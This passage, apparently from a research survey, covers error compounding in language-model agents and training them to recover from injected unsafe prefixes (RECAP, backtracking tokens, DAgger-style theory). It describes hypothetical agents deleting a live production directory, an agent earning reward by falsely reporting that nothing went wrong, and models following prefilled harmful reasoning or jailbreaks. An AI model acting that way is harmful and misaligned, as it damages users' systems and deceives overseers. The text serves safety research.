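Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total error as near-quadratic, but it seems to be slower than that. The worst case would allow an excess of about 51,000% at 512 tokens. If the excess rises linearly to 61%, going from half the length to the full length multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for isolated errors and 4 for quadratic growth.

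This also makes the conflict with He and colleagues smaller than it looks. If the error grew in a straight line, the 39% for random sampling would be about 8% after 100 tokens, which is close to the longest histories in the earlier study. That is still more than He and colleagues found, but the two teams measured error differently. The results are also in doubt because the stand-in for the human writer had learned from human text too, and may judge loops and nonsense poorly.

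Arora and colleagues found a limit to testing models only on human text. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts such text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the model's average error when the preceding text was human-written, but only 0.40 with its error per token on its own text.

### Long tasks and self-conditioning

These measurements are dated because they concern small models that wrote a few hundred words at most, whereas current agents work through hundreds of steps. Analyses of long tasks usually start by assuming that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, so all $N$ steps succeed with probability $p^N$. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with $p = 0.99$, this falls below one half at 69 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, regards the formula as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed, because long runs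 tend either to go fine or to go badly off course.

The formula leaves out recovery and assumes that an error does not make the next one more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests the second assumption with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In every turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Since the model is given all the knowledge it needs in the dictionary and the plan in the words, any errors are errors of execution.

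All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the turns went on. When it had to answer directly, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A drop in accuracy even when all the earlier answers were correct would show that the length of the input hurt performance, and a further drop as the share of wrong answers rose would show that the errors did too.

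Both effects appeared, but increasing model size reduced only one of them. With a correct history, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. With errors in the history, these models still got worse as the errors became more frequent. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier ones. They suspect that it comes from the ability to learn a task from examples in the input. A history full of wrong sums is also a set of examples, and larger models are better at continuing the pattern.

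The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to write out their steps did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the reasoning models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may pay less attention to the history, since their old reasoning is deleted after each turn and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The second explanation fits the finding that removing old turns from the input also helped a model that did not reason. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well, partly because the checks used up the available input length and contained mistakes.

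Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total is wrong. A model that corrected an earlier mistake by restoring the true total would be marked wrong for that turn. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can keep working accurately after an error, but not whether it can repair one.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged from the descriptions that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. Nobody reran the agents with the earlier errors removed, so those errors may have been a symptom of a task that was too hard rather than a cause of later errors.

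### Mistakes in the conversation

In follow-up work, *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found similar effects outside arithmetic. They asked models a question again after a wrong answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 38% of their performance on spatial mathematics and 40% on programming. Performance fell by at least another 14% when the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Gemini was allowed to reason first, with up to 2,048 tokens, so limited reasoning may not be enough to prevent the effect when the wrong answer is in the context to copy.

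A forced token can affect a model's later answers even when it is not a mistake. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a "Yes" or a "No" into the model's earlier turn and then asked a different question about the same subject, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?" after "Is chess a sport?" Switching this single token changed the probabilities of the next answer in all 22 open-weight models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were not told to be consistent. Armstrong traced the influence to one direction in each model's internal activity. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the effect, whereas removing a random one left most of it. All the models answered without reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning would weaken the effect.

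### Whether training on own outputs is a cure

Even if earlier errors do harm, training a model on its own output may not remove that harm, or may do more harm than it removes. He and colleagues ran their test on ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without any teacher forcing. It did better when continuing its own text than when continuing human text, the reverse of exposure bias, but its creators acknowledged that it produced worse text than a teacher-forced model.

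More recently, Nam and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers did not stop small models from repeating mistakes in the conversation, even though it trains entirely on the model's own output. When they added made-up wrong answers to the conversation and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway, it performed 43–60% better after such mistakes than with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is likely because a model that answers each question once never has to continue from its own wrong answer, however much of its own text it trains on. The added mistakes are forced starts, and here they gave the model practice in continuing from a wrong answer, which its unforced runs had left out.

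### Returning to fluent text and abandoning a plan

In the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed, the model returned to normal writing after a shuffled history. That history contained no plan for the model to carry out, and in human text a garbled passage is usually followed by a readable one, so predicting the next word well was enough to recover.

A bad plan can be fluent. Line 6 of the disk-cleaning transcript, which proposes to delete `shop-prod`, is grammatical and follows sensibly from the lines before it. In most text, a person who announces a command then issues it, so a model trained to predict text will find the deletion command a likely continuation. If the agent writes that command without a typing error, it will count as a success on every measure of fluency in this dispute. To recover in the sense that matters for safety, the agent has to write something that is less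 likely than the deletion command, given the transcript.

Experiments with agents suggest that this is hard. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) describes research agents that keep opening pages from a search even though the summaries already show that the search has failed. They tend to stay with a query because they wrote it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds that small models become more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. A second failure of the same command raised the log-probability of another attempt by 3.33, making it about 28 times as likely. The text of the command itself seems to be the cause, since quoting it in the error message made repetition even more likely.

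Models do abandon errors in some settings. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error led to a wrong answer. But these questions have fixed answers that the model can still work out from the question, and ignoring the bad step is as good as correcting it.

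Deleting old turns helped in the running-sum task because the model needed only the latest total. An agent often needs to know what it has done, because the effects of its actions remain. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) states this case in its title. If the disk-cleaning agent has removed `shop-prod` and someone deletes that line from the transcript, its next commands may be free of self-conditioning, but the shop will still be offline and the agent will have no record of why.

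An agent's recovery rate can matter as much as its error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. Suppose a clean run has a 1% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing. Without recovery, a run lasts 120 steps on average. A 5% chance per step of repairing the error raises the average to 220 steps, and a 50% chance raises it to 1,120. Agents with these three recovery rates could write equally fluent text at every step.

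## What do these results predict for safety recovery learned from injected prefixes?

A trainer who wants an agent to recover more often can write bad starts for it and reward the recoveries, as in the disk-cleaning episode. DAgger and scheduled sampling were designed for other purposes, but the results about them rest on simple arguments about which states a model trains on and what it learns there, and those arguments also apply to injected prefixes. They lead to six predictions, each given with an observation that would count against it.

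### Prefixes should resemble the agent's own failures

Let $\rho(s)$ be how often a state $s$ occurs in training and $d(s)$ how often the deployed agent reaches it. Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss in that state, for instance the probability that the run ends badly. Then

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{d(s)}{\rho(s)}\,\ell(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s \rho(s)\,\ell(s), \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

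The first step multiplies and divides by $\rho(s)$, and the second replaces every ratio with the largest one. If an agent fails from 1% of its training states, and no state is more than five times as common in use as in training, it fails from at most 5% of the states it meets in use. If the agent meets a state that never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) states that the ratio is finite only if the training distribution includes every state that occurs in the other distribution.

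Spencer and colleagues combine this ratio with the recoverability constant $u$. If a cloned policy has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, its error rate on the states it reaches itself is at most $C\varepsilon$. Its extra cost over $T$ steps is therefore at most $TCu\varepsilon$ or $T^2\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. In a 100-step task with $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, $u = 1$ and $C = 10$, these bounds are 1 and 10, so the extra cost is at most 1.

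Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for reinforcement learning. In their setting, the trainer chooses a distribution $\mu$, called a restart distribution, and starts the learner in states drawn from it. A collection of injected prefixes is a restart distribution. They used restarts because a policy learns little in states it seldom visits. In their two-state example, the policy learned to stay in one state, which cut its time in the other from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, and it stopped improving for a very long time.

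Suppose training from $\mu$ continues until no other policy could choose actions that are better by more than $\varepsilon$ on average, in the states that the current policy $\pi$ reaches from $\mu$. For ordinary starts $D$, they show that

$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

Here $\eta_D$ is the average reward from ordinary starts, $\pi^*$ is now an optimal policy, $d_{\pi^*,D}$ is how often that policy visits each state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

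This ratio concerns the states an optimal policy visits, whereas the first inequality concerns the states the deployed policy visits. The difference matters for safety because an optimal disk-cleaning agent never plans to delete `shop-prod`, so the theorem does not require any prefixes with that plan. In principle, the agent could learn never to form such a plan. The prefixes are for an agent that will still occasionally make this mistake, and the first inequality applies to that agent.

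Prefixes should therefore resemble the policy's own failures, and the trainer should collect new ones as the policy changes. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) describe the problem with fixed data for learners that first model a system and then derive a policy from the model. If all the data come from one fixed source, the performance guarantee depends on how far the learned policy's states differ from that source, which nobody can know in advance because the policy is learned from the data. Collecting data from each new policy removes this dependence. When they taught a simulated helicopter to hover, training on a fixed source worked well for only one of the three sources they tried, while repeated collection eventually worked with all three.

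This prediction would be weakened if prefixes collected once from another model improved recovery from the agent's own hazards as much as fresh prefixes from the agent itself. Setlur and colleagues report something close to this in mathematics, where a Llama model learned as well from the beginnings of a Qwen model's solutions as from its own. But those solutions were correct, so a good policy might pass through the same states, which are the ones that matter in Kakade and Langford's ratio. There is less reason to expect two models to make the same mistakes.

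### How a fifty-fold gain can shrink

Suppose a coding agent reaches a hazard, such as a plan to delete a live directory, in 10 of 100,000 runs, and 5 of those 10 runs end badly. The trainer then has the agent practise on injected prefixes until its failure rate on them falls from 50% to 1%.

If the prefixes represent only 60% of the agent's own hazards, and it still fails in half of the others, the expected number of bad runs is

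$$10 \times (0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 2.06.$$

The agent has become fifty times safer on the trainer's test but only 2.4 times safer in use.

| Share of the agent's hazards that the prefixes represent | Bad runs in 100,000 | Improvement in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 50-fold |
| 90% | 0.59 | 8.5-fold |
| 80% | 1.08 | 4.6-fold |
| 60% | 2.06 | 2.4-fold |
| 30% | 3.53 | 1.4-fold |

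At 60%, the missing hazards cause 2.00 of the 2.06 bad runs. Even perfect recovery on the prefixes would prevent only the other 0.06 bad runs, while raising the share from 60% to 80% would prevent almost one bad run.

The constant $C$ is infinite in this example because 40% of the hazards never occur in training. If those hazards made up even 4% of the prefixes, $C$ would be $0.4/0.04 = 10$. An average failure rate of 1% on the prefixes would then guarantee that the agent fails on at most 10% of its own hazards, or one bad run in 100,000. In the worst case, all the failures would be in that 4%, where the agent would fail a quarter of the time.

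A trainer could easily overlook the problem. A few hundred forced episodes are enough to show a drop from 50% to 1%, but detecting the change in ordinary runs would take hundreds of thousands of them. Even 300,000 runs of each agent would produce only about 15 bad runs before training and 6 after.

### The lesson has to fit the state

Huszár showed that scheduled sampling teaches the wrong probabilities, because the target still comes from the original text even when the model has read something else. Reward-based training has no such target. The agent continues from its current state, and a grader scores the result. In the example with the texts "yes yes" and "no no", a model that has just read "yes" would earn a reward only by writing "yes", whether or not the first word was forced.

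Training on injected prefixes can teach safety recovery only if the grader considers the whole state. Suppose a prefix contains a command that deleted customer records, and the grader reads only the agent's final message. The agent could then earn full marks by reporting that nothing went wrong. The risk is smaller if the prefix contains only reasoning, because reasoning changes nothing outside the text.

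A trainer can also append a prewritten refusal to each prefix and train the model to predict it. If the user asked for help with a crime, the refusal fits any prefix. But the engineer with the full disk made a legitimate request. Replying "I can't help with that" leaves the disk full, and if the prefix has already stopped the shop's database, the database stays down too. An agent trained this way may learn to abandon a task when it should repair the damage.

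The model should also not train towards the injected tokens themselves. In supervised training this requires a mask, like the one that Lauffer and colleagues put over the student's turns. The danger is smaller in reinforcement learning if all the runs in a group continue from the same prefix. The advantages $\hat{A}_i$ in a group add up to zero, so the contributions to the prefix cancel:

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{prefix}) = 0.$$

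The runs' contributions no longer cancel if the trainer divides each one by the run's length, because short runs then count for more. If recoveries tend to be shorter than failures, the update makes the bad plan more likely. A mask always prevents this.

A masked prefix does not force the model to adopt the ideas in it. On one problem from Setlur and colleagues, more than half of the prefixes mentioned a particular theorem, and the model at first used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. Over training it used that theorem less and less, and switched to another that it had initially tried less than 2% of the time.

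Even so, the model has to learn not to rely on what it reads in its own earlier turns. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a sequence model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the task. Suppose the engineers in the training text deleted directories only after checking them, but the text doesn't show the checks. A plan to delete a directory is then evidence that someone has checked it. When the agent reads the plan in line 6 of its transcript, it may make the same inference, although nobody has checked the directory. Practice on unchecked plans, with a reward that depends on the outcome, gives the agent an incentive to do the check itself.

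This prediction would be doubtful if agents trained on a fixed refusal were as good at repairing half-finished legitimate tasks as agents trained by reward from the same prefixes. It would also be doubtful if supervised training on the injected plans did not make such plans more common in ordinary runs.

### Ordinary starts must stay in the mix

In the disk-cleaning episode, the reward depends only on what the agent does from line 7 onwards, so it cannot discourage the agent from writing line 6. If training from prefixes alone made the agent hastier, so that it reached a hazard in 20 of 100,000 runs instead of 10, the expected number of bad runs in the 60% example would rise from 2.06 to 4.12. The improvement in actual use would shrink from 2.4-fold to 1.2-fold. If the agent reached hazards 2.5 times as often, it would cause slightly more harm than it did without the training.

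Success at recovery can weaken the incentive to avoid hazards. An agent that fails in half of the hazards it enters loses an average of 0.5 successes per hazard. If it fails in only 1%, it loses 0.01, so its incentive to avoid them is fifty times smaller. Training from ordinary starts preserves some of this incentive, and a trainer can add a separate penalty for making the dangerous plan.

An agent can also learn to drop good plans. If every training episode begins with a bad plan, dropping the current plan is always right during training. Suppose the agent learns to drop 95% of bad plans and 10% of good ones. In 100,000 ordinary runs, 10 of which contain a bad plan, it would drop 9 or 10 of the bad plans and about 10,000 good ones.

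Kakade and Langford warn of this kind of trade-off. A policy that chooses the best action in every state is optimal from any start, but when the learner is limited to a restricted set of policies, the best one for the restart distribution may do badly from ordinary starts. They suggest training on a mixture of the two distributions, $(1-\beta)\mu + \beta D$. Setlur and colleagues train on three problems with a prefix for every problem without one. They prove that the two kinds of problem do not conflict, since a policy that can solve a problem from scratch can also finish a correct partial solution. The proof assumes that the prefixes come from correct solutions, so it does not cover unsafe prefixes.

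Ross and Bagnell take half their data from a chosen set of states and half from running the current policy. They consider an even balance crucial because a learner may ignore whichever kind of data is scarce. In the hovering task, they compared this even split with an older method that used the expert only in the first of 50 rounds, so the expert's share of the data fell to 2%. The older method improved at first and then stalled.

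If half of the training episodes are ordinary runs of the current policy, every state is at least half as common in training as in use, and $C$ is at most 2. Forced starts are still needed to make rare states common enough to learn from. The inequality multiplies the average loss over all training states, and without forced starts, hazards that occur in 10 of 100,000 runs hardly affect that average. To guarantee no more than one bad run in 100,000, the trainer would have to push the average failure rate below 0.0005%.

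The prediction is wrong if an agent trained only on unsafe prefixes completes ordinary tasks as well as an agent trained on a mixture, and enters hazards no more often.

### Prefixes should end while recovery is still possible

DAgger's guarantee is weak where mistakes are irreversible and $u$ is large. Reinforcement learning from a forced start has a similar limit, because the model can learn only from differences between better and worse continuations. If the prefix ends after the agent has deleted `shop-prod` with no backup, the shop is offline in all 16 runs, so a reward for keeping it online is always 0 and the group provides no training signal. If the prefix ends just before the delete command instead, the same reward separates the runs that stop from the runs that go ahead.

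The trainer therefore has to end every prefix before the irreversible act, but some should end close to it. An agent that has practised only on prefixes ending at early warning signs may never have seen a state in which it has already typed half of the command. Varying the end point, from the first sign of a bad plan to the last moment before the act, covers more of the states the agent will meet.

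An irreversible act also seldom ends the task. Deleted files can remain on a disk until new data overwrite them, so an agent that stops writing to the disk and alerts the engineer may still recover some of the shop's files. Prefixes that end after the deletion could teach this if honest reports and careful responses earn more reward than false or careless ones. But they would teach the agent only to limit the damage, without making the deletion less likely.

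That last claim can be tested by training one agent only on prefixes that end after a deletion and another on prefixes that end just before one. The claim would be wrong if deletions in unforced runs fell as much for the first agent as for the second.

### Recognisable prefixes can teach a rule that applies only to them

Suppose all injected prefixes share a feature that the agent's own transcripts lack, such as a slightly formal tone. The agent could then learn to stop whenever a plan is dangerous, or to stop only when a plan is dangerous and the transcript sounds formal. Both rules produce the same behaviour in forced episodes, so they earn the same reward, but only the first protects the web shop when the agent's own transcript contains a dangerous plan.

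The braking car that Spencer and colleagues describe learned a similar shortcut. If a feature distinguishes every forced state from natural ones, $C$ in the coverage inequality is infinite, even if the prefixes include every kind of hazard.

Adding ordinary starts is necessary for other reasons, but it does little to rule out the second rule. Only about 5 in 50,000 ordinary training runs would contain a natural hazard, and an agent that handled these as badly as before would fail in 2 or 3 of them. Mixing could even make the agent more likely to learn the shortcut, because the formal tone would then reliably indicate whether to stop or carry on. A trainer can weaken this signal by also injecting prefixes in which the plan is good, so that the tone no longer indicates what to do and the agent has to judge the plan.

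To look for such features, developers could train a classifier, like the discriminator in professor forcing, to tell injected transcripts from natural ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the agent probably has no easy shortcut. If it does well, the agent could use a shortcut but may not.

If an agent can reliably identify injected prefixes but recovers equally often from matched injected and natural hazards, that would be evidence that agents are less likely to learn the shortcut than the argument suggests.

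### The gain is small where the agent can already recover

Training on injected prefixes can only prevent failures that would otherwise happen. If the agent in the example already recovered from 98% of its hazards, it would have 0.2 bad runs in 100,000, and even perfect training could prevent only those.

Demonstrations can also make the extra practice unnecessary. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and enough demonstrations solve the problem. The researchers place the field's standard benchmarks at this level and found that behaviour cloning did very well on them. At the middle level, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, but the expert visits every relevant state now and then. $C$ is therefore finite, and the learner can use a simulator and the old demonstrations to correct for the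 difference between how often it and the expert visit each state. At the hardest level, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and also reaches states that the expert never visits, so it needs further help from the expert.

Injected prefixes should help most at the hardest level, where recorded behaviour contains no recoveries. They should help less if the training data already show engineers noticing a wrong command, stopping and repairing the damage. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* is consistent with this, since under its assumptions demonstrations alone do as well as interaction.

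Agents that rarely fail have little to gain from injected prefixes. This is a matter of arithmetic, so no experiment can refute it. The claim about demonstrations, however, would be wrong if agents trained on many demonstrated recoveries gained as much from injected prefixes as agents that had the same initial failure rate but had seen no such recoveries.

### Where the analogy is weak

In DAgger, an expert can give the right action in every state, whereas training from injected prefixes usually has only a reward. Li and colleagues write DAgger and reinforcement learning as the same kind of update, which makes action $a$ in state $s$ more likely in proportion to a weight $w(s,a)$. In DAgger the expert supplies the action and the weight is always 1, while in reinforcement learning the policy supplies the action and the weight is its advantage, which is negative for bad actions. A policy trained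 by reinforcement learning therefore cannot learn a recovery that it never tries. If restoring a snapshot is the only way to save the shop, and the agent tries this once in 10,000 attempts, an expert could teach it with a few labels, but a group of 16 runs would almost never contain an example. Without an expert, DAgger's guarantee does not apply either, because it compares the learner with the expert.

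Having an expert would solve only part of the problem. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that DAgger suits tasks such as robot control, where an expert can judge each step as it happens and is usually right. Many of a language-model agent's actions can be judged only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. A reward at the end of the run reflects these later results, but it does not show which actions led to them.

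The coverage argument is also too pessimistic about pretrained models. Taken literally, it treats every state as separate, and because almost every long transcript is unique, $C$ would be infinite for any collection of prefixes. The argument is useful only if it applies to kinds of states, and the right way to group them depends on what the model treats as similar.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this can matter. If a policy has separate parameters for every state, ordinary gradient methods necessarily depend on the largest ratio, even when the gradient is known exactly. If the value of an action is instead a weighted sum of features that many states share, the starting states only need to cover those features well, even if there are infinitely many states.

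Language models apply what they learn in some states to others. Setlur and colleagues trained models only on mathematics problems with a partial solution supplied as a prefix, and the models also got better at the same problems without one. This improvement took longer when all the training prefixes were long. The result is evidence that models don't strictly need to train from ordinary starts, at least when the prefixes are correct.

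With similar sharing between hazards, practice on the represented 60% might also cut the failure rate on the other hazards from 50% to 25%. The example would then have 1.06 bad runs instead of 2.06, and the agent would be 4.7 times safer in use. But a habit of stopping could also spread to ordinary tasks in which nothing is wrong.

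## What have experiments with injected unsafe reasoning found?

The experiments most directly relevant to these predictions insert text into models that answer questions. The later ones insert reasoning, so their results are only weak evidence about inserted actions, which also change things outside the transcript.

### Supervised forerunners

Work on recovery began with *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety-trained chat models differed from the same models before safety training mainly in their first few output tokens. One safety-trained model began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made such models continue from the opening of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. They attribute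 this to training that rarely includes harmful openings. People don't naturally write examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalized for how it would continue one. The researchers made the models more robust to several known attacks through supervised training on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) later got a similar effect by training on preferences in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, this suppressed unsafe tokens nearly three times as strongly as standard preference training.

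In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a special reset token when an answer starts unsafely. The software then deletes everything before the token, so the user sees only the new answer. For training, the researchers took unsafe answers from an existing dataset and cut them at random points until a classifier judged the remaining opening unsafe. They trained the model to follow this opening with the reset token and a safe answer, and masked the opening out of the loss. After supervised training alone, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters used the reset token on only 0.2% of the test prompts, and 4.8% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.3% without the method. The researchers then added preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. In some pairs the better answer included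 a reset, and in others the worse answer reset after a safe opening. After this the model reset on half of the test prompts, and only 1.5% of its answers were unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) points out that a full reset wastes a lot of text if the problem appears late, and has the model step back by a chosen distance instead.

### Models follow the reasoning they start from

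Peng and colleagues first measured how much an inserted opening affects models that have had no recovery training. They tested six models. Five had learned to reason by imitating the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the sixth, Qwen3-4B, was trained differently. Each model received 313 harmful requests, either alone or with the first 200 words of another model's reasoning inserted as the start of its own. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

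| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama 8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

The 1.5B model's reasoning lowered the average safety score of the four larger models in its group from 58 to 37. The 32B model's score fell the most, although it had been the safest of the four. Peng and colleagues also report that the 32B model's reasoning raised the others' safety by 91.7%, but this figure is an average of relative gains and comes mostly from the smallest model. The average score rose by 20 percentage points, from 44 to 64. Qwen3-4B, whose own reasoning was safer than the 32B model's, became less safe when given either model's reasoning.

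Results in mathematics were similar. The 32B model solved 89.8% of a set of problems by itself and 82.8% when it continued from the 1.5B model's reasoning. The models therefore tended to match the quality of the reasoning they continued. Similarly, the models that Sinha and colleagues studied made more mistakes after seeing mistakes in their history.

### Training against wrong reasoning

The training method that Peng and colleagues built on this finding is called RECAP, for Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling. A prefix is counter-aligned if following it would lead to the wrong kind of answer. They prepared two kinds before training started:

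- For harmful prompts, the 7B Qwen model wrote five samples of reasoning per prompt. The researchers kept one that a safety classifier judged unsafe. If the classifier passed all five, they kept the one it rated least likely to be safe. They used the first 500 words.
- For harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, they first trained the 7B model on safety examples alone until it refused too often. Its arguments for refusing became the prefixes.

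With only the first kind, a model could earn full reward in every forced episode by refusing. The second kind makes refusal wrong in some of them, so the model has to judge the request. But every prefix is still misleading, so a model could also do well by arguing against whatever is in its context. RECAP includes no prefixes with sound reasoning, which would expose this habit.

The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and 3,000 mathematics problems. Half of the prompts in the first two groups received a prefix. For harmful prompts, the reward was a guard model's graded score for the final answer. For harmless prompts, it depended on whether the model helped, and for mathematics problems, it depended on whether the solution was correct. The comparison models trained on the same prompts with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but without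 prefixes.

The scores below are percentages of safe answers, except in the last row. A jailbreak prompt disguises a harmful request, for example as fiction or role play.

| Test | Llama 8B, no prefixes | Llama 8B, RECAP | Qwen 14B, no prefixes | Qwen 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 79.2 | 98.7 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
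| Jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) | 72.9 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts (Fortress) | 68.9 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

RECAP had almost no room to improve results on plain harmful requests. The improvement on jailbreak prompts is more interesting because those tests insert no reasoning. A disguised request can lead a model to start planning an answer before it has worked out the user's intent, which puts it in the kind of state that RECAP uses in training. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model stopped to reconsider in 74% of its runs, compared with 44% for the model trained without prefixes.

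A model could learn to change direction wherever an inserted prefix ends, which would be useless when all the reasoning is its own. When the model reconsidered in the test with inserted reasoning, it first did so in the first quarter of its own text only 31% of the time, and in the last quarter 12% of the time. This is evidence against a simple reaction to the end of the prefix, but not against the model recognizing inserted text in some other way.

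Human grading seems to confirm the safety gains found by the automatic grader. Three people judged a sample of 250 answers and rated 92.8% of RECAP's answers safe, compared with 82.0% without prefixes. The automatic grader gave 93.6% and 82.4%. RECAP also did better on several unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, and 97% of its answers were safe after three successive insertions of unsafe reasoning, compared with 70% without prefixes.

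Peng and colleagues also trained the 8B model with the 2024 reset token. The resulting model gave safe answers in 67.5% of cases with inserted reasoning, fewer than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and no prefixes. Two members of the RECAP team had worked on the 2024 method, so unfamiliarity with it probably doesn't explain the low score.

### How many prefixes, how long, and how wrong

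To find out which features of the prefixes mattered, the RECAP team trained the 8B Llama model on 2,000 safety-related prompts. They put prefixes only on harmful prompts and varied the share that had one.

| Share with a prefix | Safe with inserted reasoning | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5 | 69.2 | 71.3 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 | 96.0 |
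| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 82.7 | 89.8 |

Jailbreak safety peaked when three quarters of the harmful prompts had prefixes, but Peng and colleagues chose one half, because going from one half to three quarters lowered the score on a second helpfulness test from 94.1 to 90.4. When all harmful prompts had prefixes, safety fell on both sets of jailbreak prompts but kept rising in the test with inserted reasoning. A trainer who looked only at that last test would have picked the wrong setting. The researchers think jailbreak safety fell because the model no longer learned to begin safe reasoning by itself.

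This supports keeping ordinary starts in the mix, but leaving them out did only moderate harm. The model trained with prefixes on every harmful prompt still did 11 points better on WildJailbreak than the model trained with none. Its harmless prompts always had ordinary starts, so the experiment didn't test training from prefixes alone.

Longer prefixes improved safety up to a point. Safety on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9% with 100 words to 83.7% with 500, then fell to 80.6% with 700. But on Fortress, 700 words gave the best result, at 86.5%. Very long prefixes more clearly reduced helpfulness, as the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 91.2% to 86.8%.

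The content of the prefixes had the largest effect. Peng and colleagues compared prefixes of unsafe and safe reasoning about the same harmful prompts. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with unsafe prefixes gave safe answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 63.4% for the model trained without prefixes and 33.9% for the model trained with safe prefixes. The untrained model scored 24.4%, so training with safe prefixes improved the score by only 9.5 points.

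The group comparison explains why. If the prefix already contains a decision to refuse, nearly all 16 continuations are refusals and earn a high reward, and the algorithm discards such groups. The few groups that remain don't train the model to begin safely or to turn back from an unsafe start. Correct openings helped in Setlur and colleagues' work on mathematics because their model could not reach those stages of a solution by itself, whereas a refusal is easy to complete once it has begun.

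The last variation changed the model that wrote the prefixes. Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy once with prefixes from the 7B Qwen model and once with prefixes from a 1B Llama model. The two versions scored within one percentage point of each other on every test. On WildJailbreak they scored 90.7% and 89.9%, compared with 80.7% without prefixes. Peng and colleagues conclude that a trainer can generate counter-aligned prefixes once and reuse them for policies from other model families.

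### Collecting the policy's own failures

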